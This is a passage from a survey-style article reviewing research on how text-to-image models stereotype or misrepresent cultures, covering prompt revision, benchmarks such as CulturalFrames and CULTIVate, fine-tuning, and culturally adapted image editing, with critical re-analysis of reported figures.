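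Spread alone may be closer to what most people call flattening, since it shows whether a country's typical words turn up in unrelated prompts. Finland and Switzerland are still among the worst contexts on spread, so the finding doesn't depend on the choice of mean, though the exact ranking might.

### Testing whether revision changes the pictures

Stereotyped words in a revision do harm only if they change the picture the image model draws. Alsudais had already found in 2025 that DALL-E 3's revisions added the word "traditional" for 50.3 percent of the pictures that showed traditional attire and 16.6 percent of those that didn't, so Urman and colleagues' description of revision as a "previously undocumented" source of stereotyping is a little too strong. But Alsudais's figures can't establish which part of the system was responsible, because an image model might dress people from certain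 countries in robes whether or not the prompt includes "traditional".

In the first results from WORLDVIEW, prompts whose revisions had high markedness also tended to produce pictures with high markedness, with Spearman correlations of 0.27 for DALL-E 3, 0.28 for GPT-Image-1.5 and 0.50 for Imagen 4. These results have the same weakness, because the country's name could be affecting both the revisions and the pictures.

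To separate the effect of prompt revision from that of the image model, Urman and colleagues used SDXL Lightning and FLUX.2-dev, two open image models with no revision step. They gave each model the original prompts and GPT-Image-1.5's revisions of them, and kept all other settings the same. A vision-language model described each picture, and the researchers computed markedness and flattening from the descriptions. If kangaroos, for example, appear only in the pictures from revised prompts, the revisions are the cause.

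Average flattening rose from 0.75 to 0.86 with SDXL and from 0.85 to 0.98 with FLUX.2. These figures are probably on a different scale from Finland's 0.55. One of the values behind the averages is 1.29, which is too high for a mean of two fractions, and the paper's appendix describes the score in this test as prevalence plus spread. If the figures are sums, halving them gives a rise from 0.37 to 0.43 for SDXL and from 0.42 to 0.49 for FLUX.2. The relative increase is about 15 percent for both models on either scale.

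The averages also hide large differences between the four countries in the test:

| Context | Rise in flattening, SDXL | Rise in flattening, FLUX.2 |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 33.7% | 51.5% |
| Australia | 22.5% | 9.2% |
| United States | 6.6% | 1.2% |
| India | 3.6% | 2.0% |

The United Kingdom accounts for about 80 percent of the total rise with FLUX.2 and half of it with SDXL. So the clearest causal evidence of flattening concerns a country that had the second-lowest markedness in the main audit. The researchers also note that four countries are too few for a useful significance test on these scores.

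Counts of individual words are more convincing because they compare matched pictures for about 270 prompts per country. The share of FLUX.2's pictures of Britain with "union" in their descriptions (presumably from "Union Jack") rose from 11.7 to 40.1 percent. "Desert" rose from zero to 14.3 percent of the Australian pictures, "kurta" from 7.8 to 16.7 percent of the Indian ones, and "suburban" from 1.8 to 12.9 percent of the American ones. Some significant words were not cultural. For example, SDXL also produced more sunrises and sunsets for Australia and the United States, perhaps because revisions tend to add dramatic lighting.

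India is a partial exception to the claim that the revisions are the source of stereotypes, because bindis, dhotis and curry were already distinctive of pictures from the original prompts. The revisions added other markers, such as marigolds, rangoli (floor patterns made with coloured powder) and the Taj Mahal. With SDXL, India was the only country whose markedness did not rise significantly. Revision also removed some clichés, such as unpaved roads. The word "unpaved" appeared in descriptions of SDXL's Indian pictures for 6.7 percent of the original prompts and none of the revised ones.

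Whether FLUX.2 works without a revision step depends on what counts as revision. In *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, Park, An and colleagues (2025) class it among the models that use a language model to interpret the prompt, following built-in instructions called a system prompt. These instructions can change the embedding that guides the picture even if the language model never writes a new prompt. When Park and colleagues removed the system prompts from models of this type, the embeddings of neutral prompts such as "a botanist" were less strongly associated with gender.

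This doesn't undermine the comparison between original and revised prompts, since FLUX.2 processed both in the same way. But FLUX.2's pictures from the original prompts may already include associations from its own language model. SDXL is the cleaner test because its text encoders are simpler. Its median rises in markedness were smaller, at 0.003 to 0.028 compared with 0.033 to 0.084 for FLUX.2. One possible reason is that SDXL's encoders cut prompts off after 77 tokens (words or pieces of words), so the ends of long revisions may not have reached the image model.

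The larger limitation is that this test covers only four English-speaking contexts and one system's revisions. Urman and colleagues left out other languages because the language of a prompt can by itself change the picture. Their main causal test therefore doesn't cover the audit's most striking examples, the snow in Finland and the pyramids in Egypt.

### Why Finland and Switzerland score so high

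Urman and colleagues present their results as a contrast between the United States and non-Western or non-Anglophone contexts. The flattening scores don't fit a simple division between the West and everyone else, because two rich European countries are among the worst and Romania is among the best.

The type of word may be part of the explanation. Snow, pines and mountains can go in the background of almost any outdoor scene, and of many indoor scenes with a window, while a dish or a garment fits only some prompts. Australia, like Finland and Switzerland, has few distinctive words, but those it has, such as "eucalyptus" and "outback", appear almost everywhere. China, Ukraine and Romania have more distinctive words, but these appear mostly with relevant subjects. If this explanation is right, a country known for its landscape will tend to get a higher flattening score than one known for its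 food and clothes, even if the language model's associations with both countries are equally narrow.

People also differ in how much they mind stereotypes. In evaluations by Kiden and colleagues, Swiss participants recognised the stereotypes in generated pictures of their country but saw them as an idealised image that Switzerland promotes, partly to attract tourists. Ugandan participants thought the stereotypes in pictures of Uganda could damage tourism. So flattening scores, though useful for finding where a system repeats itself, are a poor guide to where it does the most harm.

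### Separating language from country

Part of Finland's markedness score of 0.47 could come from the change of language, since its prompts were in Finnish or Swedish and the prompts with no country were in English. But language can't explain the whole ranking, because Germany's prompts were in German and it still had lower markedness than Australia, whose prompts were in English.

The added words allow a better check of whether country or language matters more, because WORLDVIEW includes several countries in more than one language. In DALL-E 3, revisions of English and Hindi prompts for India share nine of their top ten added words, and revisions of Finnish and Swedish prompts for Finland also share nine. Revisions of German prompts for Germany and Switzerland share only one, "winter". DALL-E 3 translated every prompt into English, which would make languages look more alike. GPT-Image-1.5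 wrote about half of its revisions in other languages, and its overlap was six words out of ten for India but still nine for Finland. The country therefore seems to matter much more than the language in determining which words a revision adds.

For the pictures themselves, Urman and colleagues offer a partial reply in a case study of Switzerland. They generated pictures from the 280 prompts in three ways, none of which used a commercial image model:

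- from the prompt in German, French or Italian, without revision
- from the English prompt with "in Switzerland" added, without revision
- from GPT-Image-1.5's revision of that English prompt

Comparing pictures from unrevised prompts in different languages shows the effect of language, while the revised and unrevised English prompts show the effect of revision. Each comparison used the cosine distance between descriptions of the pictures. Revision alone gave a median distance of 0.78 with SDXL and 0.69 with FLUX.2, and the new words included "lederhosen" and "fondue". Changing only the language mostly added words with no obvious link to Switzerland, such as "billboard" and "stovetop". Changing both gave slightly larger distances than revision alone, 0.85 to 0.89 with SDXL and 0.71 to 0.75 with FLUX.2.

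The distances are hard to interpret because any revision that adds clothes, lighting and a background moves a picture away from the one the bare prompt produces, even if it adds nothing Swiss. Revising the prompts that name no country and measuring how far those pictures move would show how much of the 0.78 is ordinary embellishment. Urman and colleagues also kept cases in which the image model failed to interpret the German, French or Italian prompt, which probably exaggerates the effect of language. Compared with the distances, the lederhosen and fondue are better evidence that revision adds clichés outside the English-speaking countries, but Switzerland is only one country and may not be typical.

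### Revision without stereotypes

Prompt revision can also be used to make pictures more accurate or more varied. *Culture-TRIP* (2025) describes a method in which a language model refines a prompt over several rounds so that the image model draws a particular cultural object more accurately. In *Using LLMs as prompt modifier to avoid biases in AI image generators* (2025), language models rewrote prompts to reduce bias. For "African house", the original prompt produced four almost identical pictures, while the revised prompts produced a wider range of African styles. Results for "Iraqi car" were mixed. One revision led to a futuristic hypercar in the desert, and another to an electric car in a showroom that could have been in any country.

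Results therefore depend on the language model's instructions and how well it follows them. Outsiders can't inspect the revision step in DALL-E 3 or Imagen 4. If the stereotypes come mainly from instructions to add vivid local detail, changing the instructions would be an easy fix. But if the language model would write about snow in Finland under any instructions, developers would have to change the model or check its revisions before using them. Urman and colleagues leave open whether changing the revision step would be enough, and the Indian pictures suggest that the image model sometimes needs fixing too.

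Companies have since withdrawn the audited systems or announced plans to do so. OpenAI removed DALL-E 3 from its developer service in May 2026, as Notebookcheck reported, and set December 1 as the shutdown date for GPT-Image-1.5. Google planned to shut down all its Imagen models as early as August, according to Firebase's *Migrate from Imagen to a Gemini Image model ("Nano Banana")*. OpenAI still revises prompts automatically, according to *Image generation*, its guide for developers, which also covers the later GPT-Image-2. In the guide's example, the revised version of a request for a tabby cat hugging an otter adds that both animals are "cute and friendly". The WORLDVIEW prompts and code are public, so researchers can repeat the audit on newer systems if companies still let them read the revised prompts.

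## How accurately generated images show different cultures

Besides stereotyping a culture, an image model can draw the wrong dish, or the right dish with the wrong ingredients. The markedness and flattening scores that Urman and colleagues use could miss either mistake. To measure accuracy, researchers usually show generated pictures to people from the country depicted and ask whether they are right. They began with single objects, which are easy to name and check, and later moved on to greetings, ceremonies and family life.

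### Food, clothing and buildings

Kannen, Ahmad and colleagues introduced CUBE, an early benchmark for objects, in *Beyond Aesthetics* (2024). They collected about 300,000 cultural items from eight countries, mostly from the Wikidata knowledge base, and turned 1,000 of the best-known ones into prompts. Raters in each country scored pictures from two 2023 models, Google's Imagen 2 and Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), for faithfulness to the item and, separately, for realism. One picture of sushi got the highest mark for faithfulness but the lowest for realism, because the fish looked like glossy plastic. Brazil, Turkey and Nigeria had relatively low scores, especially for faithfulness, even though the prompts covered only popular items.

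Bayramli, Suleymanzade and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Models Through a Global Lens*, introduced CultDiff, which covers 50 buildings or landmarks, 50 garments and 50 dishes from each of ten countries. They tested SDXL and two models from 2024, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and FLUX.1-dev. Raters saw three real photographs of each item next to one generated picture. They scored from 1 to 5 how similar the picture was to the photographs, how well it matched the prompt and how realistic it looked. These are the countries with the highest and lowest averages for overall similarity:

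| Model | Buildings | Clothing | Food |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | South Korea, China | Pakistan, China | United States, China |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | Azerbaijan, Pakistan | Mexico, China | Mexico, South Korea |
| FLUX.1-dev | United Kingdom, Spain | Mexico, Ethiopia | United States, Ethiopia |

The table only partly supports Bayramli and colleagues' conclusion that the models do better for countries with plenty of data than for countries such as Ethiopia, Azerbaijan and Indonesia. The researchers class China as overrepresented, yet it came last in four of the nine comparisons. Azerbaijan came first in one, and Ethiopia was fifth out of ten for buildings with all three models. The scores for how well a picture matched its prompt fit the conclusion better. With FLUX.1-dev, the United States and the United Kingdom had the highest averages in all three categories. The lowest averages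 in each category were 2.28 for Azerbaijani buildings, 1.55 for South Korean food and 1.54 for Ethiopian clothing.

The rankings are also noisy. Each country had three raters, who agreed only slightly more than chance would predict. Each generated picture came from one of the three models, chosen at random, so a country's score for one model and one category depends on about 50 ratings (50 items × 3 raters ÷ 3 models).

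A harder problem is that each country's pictures were judged only by raters from that country. A low score for China could mean that the pictures are worse or that the raters are stricter. Looking at real photographs helps raters who don't know an item, but it doesn't make them equally strict. One solution would be to mix in some real photographs without telling the raters which they are. If Chinese raters gave these an average of 3.5 and Mexican raters 4.5, that would suggest much of the gap came from differences between the raters.

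*CuRe* (Rege, Nie and colleagues, 2025) covers more countries in less depth, with 300 items from 64 countries. The items are divided equally among food, art, fashion, architecture, celebrations and famous people. The pictures came from three models: Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 2022, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and FLUX.1-dev from 2024. Three people from the item's country rated each picture. The paper groups results by continent and by Global North and Global South, the United Nations' split between developed and developing economies, because country scores would mean little with fewer than five items per country on average.

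Raters judged how likely they were to find the pictured item in their country. FLUX.1-dev averaged 2.94 out of 5 among raters from the Global North and 2.73 among those from the Global South. The gap for Stable Diffusion 3.5 was only 0.06. By continent, FLUX.1-dev scored 3.29 for North America and between 2.62 and 2.84 everywhere else, with Europe (2.77) slightly below Africa (2.83). The gap for this model therefore seems to be more between North America and the rest of the world than between the Global North and South.

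The question has a weakness, seen most clearly with the Hardangerbunad, a Norwegian folk costume. Given only the name, the model generated a landscape of mountains and fjords. One Norwegian rater gave it 1, while another gave it 5 because the landscape was so Norwegian. Raters also judged how likely it was that the picture showed the named item, which is a better test of accuracy. Their average ratings on this second question ranged from 2.18 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 2.53 for Stable Diffusion 3.5, where 2 means "slightly likely" and 3 "somewhat likely".

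These averages also suggest that general progress in image quality helps less with cultural items than one might expect. Based on ratings from a public site where users compare pictures side by side, Stable Diffusion 3.5 would beat Stable Diffusion 1.5 about 93 percent of the time. But on the question about finding the item in the rater's country, version 3.5 scored only 2.99, compared with 2.72 for version 1.5.

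Stable Diffusion 1.5's training data is public, so Rege and colleagues could count how often each item's name occurs in the captions. For food, fashion, celebrations and people, items with more common names had clearly better ratings. The relationship was weak for art and architecture, where many of the names hardly occur. This is some evidence that failures with objects come from missing training pictures as well as from knowledge the model has but does not use.

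### What each added detail contributes

Rege and colleagues also propose measuring a model's knowledge of a concept by how much detail a prompt must include before the model draws it correctly. In their example, the model drew a bank when given only the word "banku", the name of a Ghanaian dumpling. Adding "from Ghana" produced a man, and then adding that banku is a type of dumpling produced a dumpling.

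To turn this into a score, they generate pictures from the category alone ("an image of a dumpling") and compute how similar the pictures of the item are to them. Call this similarity $s$. For pierogi, which models know well, the name alone gives $s = 0.83$, and for banku it gives 0.49. The score is the change in $s$ when the prompt also states the category, plus a constant:

$$\Delta = 0.5 + s(\text{name and category}) - s(\text{name})$$

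Suppose that adding "a type of dumpling" raises both similarities to 0.85 (an invented figure). Pierogi then scores 0.52 and banku 0.86. A score near 0.5 means the extra words hardly changed the picture, so the model could probably depict the item without them.

This method needs no real photographs or raters. But a high similarity shows only that the picture has become more like a dumpling, not that it has become more like banku. A Ghanaian rater said that the final picture looked like a generic dumpling and didn't reflect Ghanaian cuisine. The score also predicts human ratings only weakly. Its correlation with answers to the question about finding the item in the rater's country was between −0.16 and −0.21 for the two newer models (it should be negative, since a low $\Delta$ is good) and close to zero for Stable Diffusion 1.5.

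The method is more useful for telling whether a model lacks knowledge of an item or has it but doesn't use it. DALL-E 3 failed to draw a jebena, the Ethiopian coffee pot, even when the prompt said it came from Ethiopia, but extra detail helped with a type of Greek amphora.

### Greetings, ceremonies and family life

A prompt for a dish such as banku names what the picture must show. An accurate picture of a social scene depends much more on details the prompt leaves out, such as the sacred fire at a Hindu wedding. CulturalFrames, a benchmark by Nayak and colleagues, tests whether images show both the stated and the unstated details. It covers family, greetings, etiquette, religion and important dates in Brazil, Canada, Chile, China, Germany, India, Iran, Japan, Poland and South Africa.

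The prompts come from Cultural Atlas, an educational website that describes countries' customs using community interviews and expert checks. Nayak and colleagues extracted short statements from it and had GPT-4o, a language model, turn them into scenes. For example, the statement that Indians greet the eldest person first, and may touch an elder's feet, became a prompt for grandchildren touching their grandfather's feet at a temple. The feet and the temple are explicit expectations, while bare feet would be an implicit one, since visitors take their shoes off at Indian temples. Two language models then removed prompts that were too abstract or culturally wrong, and three people from the country concerned voted on each of the rest. This left 983 prompts, 90 to 110 per country. About a third concern important dates, so festivals have more weight in the results than in most people's lives.

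Four models each generated one picture per prompt: FLUX.1-dev, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and Google's Imagen 3, all from 2024, and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 from 2025. Safety filters blocked 295 of the 3,932 pictures, leaving 3,637. Imagen 3 accounts for 290 of the blocked pictures, or 29.5 percent of its prompts, mainly because of a policy against depicting children. Blocked prompts don't count as failures in the results, although a parent who wanted a picture of a family festival would probably count them.

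Three raters from the country judged each picture, giving 10,911 ratings in total. Raters who gave a picture less than full marks for matching its prompt also said whether the problem was explicit, implicit or both. Agreement between raters was modest. GPT-Image-1 had the highest average score, 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1, followed by Imagen 3 (0.79), Stable Diffusion 3.5 (0.66) and FLUX.1-dev (0.63).

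Overall, 44 percent of ratings were below full marks. In the abstract, Nayak and colleagues give failure rates of 68 percent for explicit expectations and 49 percent for implicit ones. It would be easy to read this as saying that models miss something explicit in two-thirds of pictures, but both figures are shares of the 44 percent. They add up to 117 percent because some failures are of both kinds. If $E$ is the share of failures with an explicit problem and $I$ the share with an implicit one, the overlap must be at least

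$$E + I - 1 = 0.68 + 0.49 - 1 = 0.17$$

The detailed results put it at 17.9 percent. Multiplying each share by 0.44 gives the share of all ratings:

| Type of problem | Share of failures | Share of all ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit only | 50.3% | 22.1% |
| Implicit only | 31.2% | 13.7% |
| Both | 17.9% | 7.9% |
| Any explicit problem | 68.2% | 30.0% |
| Any implicit problem | 49.1% | 21.6% |

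So raters found an explicit problem about 30 percent of the time and an implicit one about 22 percent of the time. These are still high rates, but many of the failures were partial. Raters could give 0, 0.5 or 1, and the four models' averages work out at about 0.73 overall. For 44 percent of ratings to cost only 0.27 points on average, about three-quarters of them must have been half marks. (This is approximate, because the averages cover only the prompts that all four models drew.)

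The percentages also make the line between explicit and implicit failures look sharper than it is. Raters highlighted the words in the prompt that the picture got wrong, and nationality words such as "Iranian" and "Japanese" were among the most common, partly because the picture lacked something specific to the country. A rater who highlights "Iranian" because the room has no Persian carpet could reasonably label the failure explicit, since the word is in the prompt, or implicit, since the carpet isn't. Some of the failures labeled explicit may therefore be implicit.

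### Different complaints from different countries

In Canada, Poland, Germany and Brazil, about two-thirds of raters' comments concerned explicit problems. In India, China and South Africa, comments were split roughly evenly between explicit and implicit problems. Raters in Japan and Iran mostly complained about implicit problems, such as missing rituals or the wrong clothes or setting, and those in Chile leaned the same way. Nayak and colleagues conclude that models increasingly miss implicit expectations in Asia and the Middle East. This is plausible, since raters in Asian countries also tended to give lower scores overall. However, the figures are shares of comments rather than rates of failure, and they partly reflect what raters in each country consider worth mentioning.

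The complaints also differed by region. Raters in Asian countries said the pictures misrepresented traditions and religious practices, often by stereotyping them. South African raters found the pictures generic or Westernised, and Canadian raters said they left out Indigenous people and the country's ethnic mix. European and South American raters had trouble finding anything specific to their country. This is consistent with a CLIP analysis of Imagen 3's pictures, in which those for Asian countries formed separate clusters while those for other regions were mixed together.

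Raters flagged 10 to 16 percent of pictures as stereotypical, depending on the model, and most often for Japan and Iran. In six of the ten countries, the commercial models received more flags than the open ones. These figures probably understate stereotyping, because each model generated only one picture per prompt. A picture of one Mexican family in embroidered clothes may be accurate. The stereotype becomes obvious only when every Mexican family is wearing them, which is hard for raters to notice when they see pictures one at a time.

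CuRe also includes ratings of stereotyping, on a scale where 5 is worst. From Stable Diffusion 1.5 to FLUX.1-dev, the ratings fell from 2.02 to 1.82 for the Global South and rose from 1.65 to 1.86 for the Global North. These changes are small compared with the spread of individual ratings. If they are real, the gap between the two groups closed partly because pictures of the Global North became more stereotyped.

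### Everyday activities in the Global North and South

*Culture in Action*, presented at the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference, is the broadest of these studies of social life. Its benchmark, CULTIVate, covers 576 activities from 16 countries in nine categories, including weddings, dances, games, greetings and eating. Most of the activities come from Wikipedia and Cultural Atlas, so the benchmark's results are not fully independent of CulturalFrames. Six models generated more than 19,000 images from prompts for "a photorealistic photo of" an activity in a particular country.

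Some failures occur because models interpret words literally. "Elephant ant man" is an Indonesian version of rock-paper-scissors, but models generated images of elephants. Other activities have several correct versions. A family eating at home in Iran might sit at a table or on the floor around a cloth called a sofreh, and a fair test has to count both as correct.

Five of the sixteen countries are in the Global North (the United States, Spain, Italy, Germany and France), and the other eleven are in the Global South. To score the pictures automatically, language models listed what each scene should contain, and a vision-language model listed what each picture did contain. Alignment is the share of expected features that appear in the picture. The overall score also subtracts points for features that don't belong and for exaggeration.

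| Model | Alignment, North | Alignment, South | Overall, North | Overall, South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| DALL-E 3 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| GPT-Image-1 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.61 | 0.57 |

Every model did better for the North. The paper reports a gap in alignment of 4 to 8 percent, but its table shows 4 to 6 percentage points, which in relative terms is 12 to 20 percent more of the expected features. The choice of model makes a bigger difference than the region: Gemini 2.5 Flash Image scored higher on alignment for the South than FLUX.1-dev did for the North. But a better model doesn't close the gap, because it raises both scores by about the same amount.

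All five Northern countries are Western, so the gap could equally be between the West and everywhere else. China doesn't fit either description, because it was consistently among the best countries, along with the United States and Germany, while South Africa, Nigeria and India were mostly in the lower half. In CultDiff, however, China often came last. This could be because CultDiff tests objects and CULTIVate tests activities. Chinese raters may also be strict, which wouldn't affect CULTIVate's automatic scores.

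Automatic scoring avoids differences in strictness between raters, but it can be less accurate for some regions. If the language models have less information about weddings in Nepal than about weddings in Italy, their list of features for Nepal will be worse, and an accurate picture could lose points. Raters marked 90 percent of the listed features as correct, so this could explain some of the gap but is unlikely to explain all of it.

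Models did best on activities that look similar in many countries, such as concerts and eating, and worst on those with local rituals, such as celebrations. Almost everything people expect to see in a concert photograph also appears in pictures from other countries, so a model can get most of it right without knowing much about the place.

### Adding cultural facts to the prompt

The easiest remedy is to state the implicit expectations in the prompt. Nayak and colleagues took the 20 lowest-scoring prompts from each country, 200 in all, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash add what models tended to leave out, such as ritual objects, family members and details of the setting. For images generated by FLUX.1-dev, the average automatic score for matching the prompt rose from 7.3 to 8.4.

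There are three reasons to be cautious about this gain. No human raters checked the new pictures, and the automatic score agrees only weakly with people's judgments. The prompts were also the lowest-scoring in the benchmark, so some probably did badly by chance and might have scored higher on a second attempt even without expansion. Finally, scores for how well a picture matches its text can reward clichés. *Culture in Action* found that these scores tend to rise when a picture exaggerates.

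Bayramli and colleagues got worse results with a similar approach. When GPT-4 wrote detailed prompts for buildings, clothes and dishes, it sometimes invented details, which made the images inaccurate. Simple prompts tended to produce more accurate images. The two results are compatible if language models are more accurate about well-known rituals, such as the fire at a Hindu wedding, which appear in a lot of text, than about rare objects, such as a particular Azerbaijani dish.

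One solution is to look up facts instead of relying on what the language model learned in training. *Culture-TRIP* does this on the grounds that adding a country's name to the prompt is not enough for less represented cultures. *SAVIER* (2026) checks pictures of Vietnamese culture against sources after they are generated, and repairs them where the evidence shows errors. Both approaches depend on accurate written descriptions, so they should work better for a famous temple than for how a family in a small town sets the table.

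Longer prompts can also change the social values a picture shows, not just its factual details. Lyu and colleagues ran FLUX.2-dev with and without a language model that expands prompts. With expansion, more pictures showed visible evidence of a social value on all six pairs of values they measured, including equality and hierarchy. A user who expands a prompt to get the right teapot may therefore also get a different relationship between the host and the guests.

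### Training on local pictures

When a model lacks knowledge of a culture, developers usually fine-tune it, which means training it further on a small, specialised collection of pictures. The module that Shi and colleagues trained is a small-scale example. Fine-tuning on a narrow collection can make a model worse at everything else, but they report that adjusting the model's cultural features left general measures of picture quality and variety almost unchanged.

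*AI for Cultural Heritage Textiles* (2026) shows that results depend heavily on the model developers start with. The researchers trained two old models to produce patterns for ulos, a handwoven cloth of the Batak people of Sumatra. They measured progress with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures and is 0 when they match exactly. For Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model from 2022, the distance fell from about 490 to about 220 over 50 passes through the training pictures, which is still very far from real ulos. Protogen, a community-made model with a wider range of styles, adapted better. The distance doesn't show whether a Batak weaver would accept the patterns, and a motif's meaning can depend on details that hardly change the distance.

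Collecting the pictures is usually the main expense of fine-tuning. *Culture-TRIP* changes the prompt instead for this reason, citing SCoFT, a fine-tuning method whose dataset covers nine cultural categories for only five countries. The communities that most need fine-tuning often have the fewest pictures for it. Bayramli and colleagues note that Japanese Stable Diffusion succeeded with a large Japanese dataset, but that underrepresented cultures may not have enough material to do the same.

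Developers have to compare many versions of a model, so evaluation adds to the cost. *Fanar 2.0* (2026) presents a set of Arabic AI models that includes an image generator. Its developers wrote 1,000 prompts about Qatari, Islamic and Arabic life and had an automatic judge score every picture on 12 criteria, including modest clothing, accurate Islamic settings and correct Arabic text. They chose automatic scoring because it is fast and cheap enough to repeat after each change and can detect small improvements. This is a sensible way to choose between versions, but a model could also learn to produce images that score higher without looking any better to people in Doha.

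### Image generators released in 2026

The models in these five benchmarks are already old:

| Model | Released | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | October 2022 | CuRe |
| SDXL | July 2023 | CUBE, CultDiff, CuRe |
| DALL-E 3 | October 2023 | CuRe, CULTIVate |
| Imagen 2 | December 2023 | CUBE |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | June 2024 | CultDiff |
| FLUX.1-dev | August 2024 | CultDiff, CuRe, CulturalFrames, CULTIVate |
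| Imagen 3 | August 2024 | CulturalFrames |
| Ideogram 2.0 | August 2024 | CuRe |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | October 2024 | CuRe, CulturalFrames, CULTIVate |
| GPT-Image-1 | April 2025 | CulturalFrames, CULTIVate |
| Qwen-Image | August 2025 | CULTIVate |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | August 2025 | CULTIVate |

Image generators have improved greatly since then. For *Qwen-Image-Bench* (2026), professional annotators rated 18 models from 1 to 10 on general criteria such as quality, matching the prompt and real-world fidelity. GPT-Image-1, the most accurate model in CulturalFrames, scored 5.25 overall, while its successor GPT-Image-2 scored 9.10 and Google's Nano Banana 2 scored 8.71. But none of the criteria is about culture. Lyu and colleagues tested the two newer models in several languages, but they assessed the values the pictures convey rather than their accuracy.

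So the 44 percent figure is probably too high for the best current models, and explicit failures have probably fallen the most, since newer models follow prompts much more closely. CulturalFrames already showed a sign of this. GPT-Image-1 had the fewest failures, split about evenly between explicit and implicit, whereas explicit failures were the largest group for FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5. Models may have improved less at meeting implicit expectations. In CuRe, a large gain in general quality came with only a small gain in cultural ratings, and in CULTIVate the gap between North and South was about as wide for the best model as for the worst.

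Repeating CulturalFrames on a current model would be a fairly small job. With one picture per prompt and three raters per picture, it would take 2,949 ratings.

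## Editing pictures for another culture

A model that draws a picture from scratch has to satisfy the prompt and the people whose culture it depicts. A model that edits an existing picture for another culture also has to keep something of the original, and much of the difficulty is deciding what to keep. Translators have long adapted films and advertisements this way. In *An image speaks a thousand words, but can everyone listen?*, Khanuja, Ramamoorthy and colleagues (2024) made this work a task for AI models, which they call image transcreation.

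### What has to stay the same

The US adaptation of the Japanese cartoon *Doraemon* replaced omelette rice with pancakes and chopsticks with forks, but kept most of the Japanese setting. The Japanese version of the American film *Inside Out* has bell peppers in place of broccoli. The two vegetables don't look or taste alike, but the scene needs a vegetable that children dislike, and in Japan that is bell peppers.

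An advertisement adapted for another culture has to keep its product and message, but almost everything else can change. Ferrero Rocher sells its chocolates in the shape of a lunar festival kite in China and a Christmas tree elsewhere. Some systems change far less, such as the one in *Human + AI for Accelerating Ad Localization Evaluation* (2025), which removes the text, fills in the background and puts a translation in the same place. This protects the brand, but it can't help if the picture means little to the new audience. Generating a new advertisement doesn't necessarily work better. In *The Face of Persuasion* (2025), image generators made advertisements for different cultures look much the same.

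A school worksheet allows less freedom because the exercise still has to work. One worksheet that Khanuja and colleagues collected asks children to count blue, violet, red and yellow Christmas trees. A Japanese version could show kadomatsu, the bamboo decorations people put out at New Year, but it would need the same number in each colour. Another worksheet uses matchsticks to measure objects, so replacing the matchstick affects which other objects can be on the page. The choice of object often matters less. One system turned cherries into flowers for Japan, and the researchers counted this as a success because children can count flowers just as well.

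In a children's story, the same swap could be a mistake, because the picture has to match the words. If the text is "My mom bought rice", an editor can change the shop and the mother's clothes, but the rice has to stay.

### Three ways to adapt a picture

Khanuja and colleagues built three pipelines from existing models for tasks such as adapting a photograph of a bowl of ramen for Brazil. The pipelines differ mainly in which part must supply knowledge of the target culture.

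1. In direct editing, an image editor called InstructPix2Pix receives the photograph and an instruction to make it culturally relevant to Brazil. The editor has to work out what Brazilians eat and also draw it. In this case it just added the colours of the Brazilian flag.
2. In the second pipeline, a vision-language model first writes a caption, "a bowl of ramen with meat and vegetables". A language model, GPT-3.5, rewrites the caption for Brazil and replaces the ramen with feijoada, a bean stew. A different image editor then changes the photograph to match the new caption.
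3. The third pipeline starts with the same two steps, but then searches for a real photograph that matches the new caption. It searches the part of the LAION dataset that comes from Brazilian web addresses.

The second pipeline gets its cultural knowledge from a language model, which has probably learned far more about Brazilian food than an image editor has. But the editor sticks too closely to the original layout. Its picture of a cup of chai for India looked unnatural because chai isn't usually served in a cup like the one in the source picture. The third pipeline avoids this problem by using real photographs, but they can have little to do with the original. A search for a sunflower against a blue sky in India returned an irrelevant picture.

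### The first results

For the simpler part of the test, people from Brazil, India, Japan, Nigeria, Portugal, Turkey and the United States chose five typical things in each of 17 categories, such as food, houses and celebrations. After checks, this gave about 580 pictures, most showing a single thing. Another 100 pictures came from worksheets and children's stories.

Raters from the target country scored each adapted picture from 1 to 5 on several questions. For the simpler pictures, an adaptation counted as successful if it scored at least 3 both for visible change and for staying in the same category as the original, such as food, and scored higher than the original for cultural relevance.

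The best pipeline succeeded with only 5 percent of the simpler pictures for Nigeria and 30 percent for Japan. On the worksheets and stories, no pipeline succeeded at all for Portugal, and the best one succeeded with 10 to 15 percent for some other countries. Direct editing did worst, partly because it often left the picture unchanged. Depending on the country, 40 to 60 percent of its pictures got the lowest score for visible change. Retrieval raised cultural relevance most often, but its results for Nigeria were very noisy, probably because there are fewer Nigerian pictures to search.

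The success rule slightly understates the models' performance. The test included pictures that already came from the target country, such as a hamburger to be adapted for the United States. These pictures need no editing, but the rule counts leaving them unchanged as a failure. About a seventh of the pictures had this problem, assuming every country's raters saw all of them. Leaving those out would raise Nigeria's figure only from 5 to about 6 percent.

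Raters could also describe patterns they had noticed. Brazilian and Portuguese raters complained about flag colours in places where they made no sense. The researchers had given flags as an example of what to look for, which may have prompted some of these complaints. Raters also reported that pictures for Portugal looked like Morocco and that pictures for Turkey contained turkeys, neither of which the researchers had suggested.

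Much of this technology is now out of date. Khanuja and colleagues also tried a newer combination, GPT-4o for captions and DALL-E 3 for pictures, which captured finer details but came too late for human evaluation. Later systems mostly still plan the changes in words before making them, and image-editing models have become much better at carrying out a plan. The studies below use different pictures and scores, so none of them updates the 5 percent figure.

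### What models draw when no country is named

*Exposing Blindspots* tests image generation and editing together. It covers China, India, Kenya, Korea, Nigeria and the United States. Its prompts fall into eight categories (architecture, art, events, fashion, food, landscape, people and wildlife) and 36 subcategories, such as snacks, houses, and brides and grooms. The researchers used five families of open models, each with a generator and an editor.

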